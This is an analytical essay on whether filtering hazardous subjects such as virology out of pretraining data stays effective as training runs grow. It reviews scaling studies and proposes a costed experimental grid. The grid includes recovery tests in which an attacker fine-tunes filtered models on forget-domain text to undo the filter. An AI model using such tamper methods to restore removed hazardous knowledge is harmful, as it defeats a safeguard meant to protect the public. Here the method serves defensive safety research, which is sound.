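In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, always with 100 tokens per parameter. They then tested whether results from small models predicted which of two corpora gives the better 1-billion-parameter model. Results at 150 million parameters predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through several sizes and extending it, but none did better than ranking the corpora at one size.

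This is encouraging, but the larger models took only about 44 times as much computation as the smaller ones, whereas Llama 3.1 405B took about 1,700 times as much as the largest matched filtering experiment. Predicting which option will do better is also easier than predicting by how much. A model trained without virology papers will almost certainly know less virology than an otherwise identical model trained with them, but a ranking doesn't show how much less.

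### Quality filters that stop helping

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, describes a case in which small runs lead to the wrong conclusion. The researchers compared random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with filtered versions of the same samples. Three simple filters kept, respectively, English pages, pages with little repetition, and pages with enough common English words. Two full pipelines, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, were much stricter, keeping 13% and about 2% of the tokens. The researchers trained each model on its sample for as many passes as helped, then measured its loss on three collections of cleaner text.

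A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on a 670-million-token sample of raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, and this showed no sign of changing after 100 billion tokens of training. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the raw text, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened.

Larger samples delayed the crossing. In 1-billion-parameter models, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. In 80-million-parameter models, it overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but never on the largest. A team that trained only 80-million-parameter models might have concluded that the filter always helps.

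Mohri and colleagues then estimated the crossing point for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, meaning the training compute above which raw text would give better results. They fitted one curve for models trained on 600 tokens per parameter and another for models trained on four passes of the data. Both curves give a crossing point near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would provide, because both use the same measured crossing points. Those points come from samples that differ in size by a factor of 15, and the full archive is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample.

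*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a gentler version of the same trend. Its method, BETR, ranks web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The researchers tried keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the tokens. In compute-optimal training, the best percentage to keep was roughly

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

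where C is training computation. This comes to about 4% at 10²⁰ operations and, by extrapolation, about 22% at 10²³.

With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters and only the training lengthened, the best percentage grew as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. At a fixed model size, computation is proportional to tokens, so this exponent is directly comparable to the compute-optimal one. A hundred times more computation raises the best percentage 3.2-fold if the model grows too, but only 1.8-fold if all of it goes into more tokens. This suggests the need to loosen a filter comes more from model size than from run length. On a second collection of web text, however, the compute-optimal exponent was only 0.14, so the difference may depend on the corpus.

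### What carries over to a filter that aims at ignorance

The crossing that Mohri and colleagues found doesn't show that hazard filters stop working at scale, because it involved quality filters, which are meant to make a model better at nearly everything. A hazard filter is meant to keep a model bad at one subject, the forget domain, so it is working if an unfiltered model does better there.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that raw text wins because a large enough model can handle bad text separately from good text and still learn something from it. They added junk to their samples, either random strings of letters or extra web pages with the words in random order. Both kinds made the smallest models worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most doses of shuffled pages than without them, presumably because a shuffled page still shows which words belong together.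 This is more worrying for safety because, if they are right, a large model will also learn more from the fragments that a hazard filter leaves behind, and scrambling a dangerous page would be a poor substitute for deleting it.

The harmless text that a filter discards also becomes more valuable at scale, but this should be a much smaller problem for hazard filters than for RefinedWeb, which discards 87% of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' broadest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents, and their narrowest removed less than 1%. The harmless text lost would come mostly from neighbouring subjects such as ordinary biology.

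The quality filters also show that an effect can change sign between a small model and a large one. This is a precedent for the reversal that Rathi and Radford worry about in hazard filtering, although the mechanism may be different.

### What a curve needs before anyone extends it

Scaling studies usually fit the loss L with a formula like this one:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the loss that no amount of training would remove. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show what goes wrong when every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters. If D = kN and the two exponents are equal, the formula becomes

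L = (A + B / k^α) / N^α + E

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets, and pairs of A and B that fit equally well can make very different predictions for any other ratio. In practice the exponents are close but not equal (a well-known estimate is 0.34 and 0.28), so A and B are still poorly determined. In experiments with about 1,900 small models, designs that varied size and tokens independently of each other gave better predictions for new models than designs that used fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons.

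Both scaling studies of hazard filtering on text used a single ratio, so they say little about heavily overtrained models.

Repeated runs matter more for measuring a change in an effect than for measuring the effect itself. Magnusson and colleagues trained every 1-billion-parameter model three times, with different starting weights and data order, and found that accuracy on most tests could have a standard deviation of as much as 2 points. With that much noise, the gap between one filtered and one unfiltered model would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the change in that gap between two token budgets would have a standard deviation of 4. A change smaller than about 8 points could easily be chance. Training three copies of every model would lower that threshold to less than 5 points.

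The measure also has to be sensitive enough to work on the smallest models. In the BETR experiments, models trained on most of the corpora did no better than guessing on MMLU until they had 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of training data. The researchers got a smooth trend from smaller models by leaving the list of options out of the question and comparing the probabilities of the answers. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' accuracy on two programming tests was useless for choosing between corpora, but comparing the probabilities the models gave to the correct solution identified the better corpus about 80% of the time.

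Magnusson and colleagues point out that a model familiar with a subject may give higher probabilities to wrong answers as well as right ones, as long as they sound relevant. A test of a hazard filter should therefore measure how much more probability the model gives to the right answer than to the wrong ones. If it measures only the right answer's probability, a model that has learned only the vocabulary of virology could score as if it had learned the subject.

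Training settings can distort the comparison too. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version of it and found that a slight increase in the learning rate changed which one gave the better model. Matched runs normally use identical settings, which may suit one corpus better than the other. Their remedy is to train the small models at a tiny learning rate, which raised the rank correlation between small and large models to above 0.95 across 23 corpora. This helps with ranking corpora, but a model trained that way learns too little to show how much hazardous knowledge it would gain in a normal run. For testing a hazard filter, tuning the learning rate separately for the filtered and unfiltered versions at the smallest budget would be better.

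Very small models need the most tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions at 268 million. They saw no trend when they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, and got an accurate one only with 256. They still advise against relying on long extrapolations of the loss, because small errors compound, and they expect research on data to need different techniques from research on model design.

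Papers should report these choices, but many don't. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fitted curve.

### A grid that would test it directly

The missing experiment would keep the model at one size, say 7 billion parameters, and train it on 500 billion, 1.5 trillion, 5 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. At each budget there would be an unfiltered model and three filtered ones, with the filter's recall set on purpose. If 0.1% of the corpus belongs to the forget domain, the models would train on this many forget-domain tokens:

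| Filter recall | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5 trillion | 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 million | 1.5 billion | 5 billion | 15 billion |
| 99% | 5 million | 15 million | 50 million | 150 million |
| 99.9% | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 5 million | 15 million |
| As complete as possible | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

The budgets and recall levels are chosen so that some models train on the same number of missed tokens at different concentrations. The model with 500 billion tokens and 99% recall trains on 5 million missed tokens, as does the one with 5 trillion tokens and 99.9% recall, but at one-tenth the concentration. Comparing these two models would show whether the number or the share of missed tokens matters, as would comparing the two that train on 15 million.

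Setting the recall is hard because nobody knows where all the hazardous text in a web corpus is. The researchers could run several filters, remove everything that any of them flags, and put back a random 1% or 0.1%, but pages that all the filters miss would also remain. To check for this, they could scatter invented facts through the corpus at known locations, as Gu and colleagues did with their biographies. Real filters tend to miss particular kinds of page, so the researchers could train one extra model with the same amount of text put back, all from a single format such as forum posts. Using a harmless forget domain, perhaps one branch of medicine, would let them publish everything, but the domain would need billions of tokens of distinct text. Otherwise the longest runs would also differ in how often they repeat it.

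Testing safety-oriented text requires two more versions of the model, one with 0.5% of this text in its training data and one with 0.05%, each compared with the unfiltered model. Again, 500 billion tokens of the first mix contain as much safety-oriented text as 5 trillion tokens of the second, 2.5 billion tokens in both cases.

Every model would then get the same post-training, a light round of supervised fine-tuning followed by heavy reinforcement learning, and be tested after each stage. The researchers should record the log-odds of refusal as well as the refusal rate. In the recovery test, they would fine-tune each filtered model on forget-domain text and count the tokens it needs to match its unfiltered counterpart and to reach a fixed score. As in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the attacker should use the learning rate that works best against each model.

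A longer run makes a model better at most things, so the effect of text the filter missed is best measured by comparison with the most completely filtered model trained on the same number of tokens. The table lists what different results would mean.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The filtered models' scores stay flat while the unfiltered model's rise | Filtering gets stronger in longer runs |
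| Equal numbers of missed tokens add equally to the score, even when diluted | Models learn from the number of missed pages, so recall has to improve as budgets grow |
| Diluted tokens add much less | The share matters, and a constant recall is enough |
| The most completely filtered model also improves steadily on the forget domain | Models work out the missing knowledge from harmless text |
| The unfiltered model levels off and the filtered ones catch up | Filtering fades once a corpus has run out of new text on the subject |
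| Recovery takes a constant share of pretraining tokens | Tamper resistance keeps pace with the budget |
| Recovery takes a constant number of tokens | Undoing the filter stays cheap however long the run |
| The lower dose of safety text works as well in a tenfold longer run | The number of safety documents matters, and a developer can reuse a fixed set |
| Heavy reinforcement learning removes the difference between the doses | Post-training decides the behaviour, whatever the pretraining text |

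Several of these could be true at once. For example, the effect of filtering might grow relative to the unfiltered model even though the most thoroughly filtered model also improves.

### What it would cost

At the protein researchers' price of $4 per chip-hour, a dollar buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, so

cost in dollars ≈ 6 × N × D / (3 × 10¹⁷)

For 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, this is 2.1 × 10²² operations, or about $70,000.

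| Training | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 500 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²² | 18,000 | $70,000 |
| One model, 1.5 trillion | 6.3 × 10²² | 53,000 | $210,000 |
| One model, 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 180,000 | $700,000 |
| One model, 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 530,000 | $2.1 million |
| A matched pair, 15 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 million | $4.2 million |
| All six versions at all four budgets | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 million | $19 million |

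These prices may be too high. Tice and colleagues paid about $35,000 for a run slightly larger than the one in the first row, and at that rate every figure would halve. But the table leaves out some expenses. Writing safety text for the 15-trillion-token run would take about 75 billion tokens, or roughly $1.4 million at *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*'s rate. Training two more copies of each version at the smallest budget would add about $840,000. Repeating the largest runs would be impractical. The BETR researchers faced the same problem and used the noise they had measured at 140 billion tokens as an estimate for 1.4 trillion. Recovery tests add little, since even fine-tuning on 1% as many tokens as the longest run costs about $21,000. Reinforcement learning could add the most, doubling the bill if it took as much computation as pretraining, as it does at some companies.

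This is a lot of money for a university but modest for the field. The full grid would cost about 15% as much as pretraining Llama 3.1 405B once. *DataDecide* used about 820,000 H100 hours on models of up to 1 billion parameters, and that much computing would almost cover a matched pair at 15 trillion tokens. O'Brien has said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research want to study how filtering scales but have lacked the computing power.

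The grid would be a much better test of token count than of parameter count. Repeating it with 1-billion-parameter models would cost a seventh as much and add a second model size, but both sizes would still be far below the frontier. A matched pair of models the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $250 million.

### Cheaper routes

Saved checkpoints can replace the shorter runs, but for this test each one needs a short final phase in which the learning rate is lowered. Magnusson and colleagues found that a model partway through training predicted the best corpus as well as a smaller finished model that had used the same amount of computation. Lourie and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut prediction error by 98%. Rofin and colleagues link that step to how easily later training disturbs a model, which would affect the recovery tests. The researchers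 could hold the learning rate steady in one long run, copy the model at 500 billion, 1.5 trillion and 5 trillion tokens, and give each copy its own final phase. If that phase adds 10% to each copy, the whole grid would cost about $13 million.

Branching late saves more, but only for interventions that start late. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the model without reflections and the one that got them only in midtraining share the same training up to midtraining. If midtraining is 10% of the run, a second version of the 15-trillion-token run would cost $210,000 instead of $2.1 million. This would work well for safety text added in midtraining, or for a filter that only covers midtraining data. It can't test a filter on the main corpus, because the model would already have learned the subject from the unfiltered part of the run.

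Starting from the models O'Brien and colleagues released wouldn't save much training either, because they were pretrained on 500 billion tokens, only 3% of a 15-trillion-token run.

A group with a budget like theirs could shrink the model instead. A matched pair with 1 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would cost about $600,000, not much more than the $476,000 they contracted for. Comparing checkpoints would show how the gap between the two models changes up to 15,000 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than Qwen3-8B's. Even the unfiltered model might do too poorly on an exam for the scores to be useful, so the test would have to rely on loss and answer probabilities. I would still fund this test first, because published experiments on text have hardly varied the token budget.

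The most informative single result would come from a frontier developer. These companies already have the corpus, the filters and the tuned settings, and whenever they release a small model, they have trained one of the two models needed for a comparison. Training a second version of Qwen3-8B that differed only in filtering, for example, would cost about $6 million. The company could keep the removed documents private, but it would have to report how much it removed and how it estimated the filter's recall. Without this information, a small difference between the two models could mean either that filtering fails at scale or that the filter missed a lot. Casper and colleagues note that existing results are hard to compare because model cards often omit the amount of data filtered and the computation spent on filtering. Scoring a few checkpoints from both runs would add very little to the cost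 and would show whether the gap was still growing when training ended.
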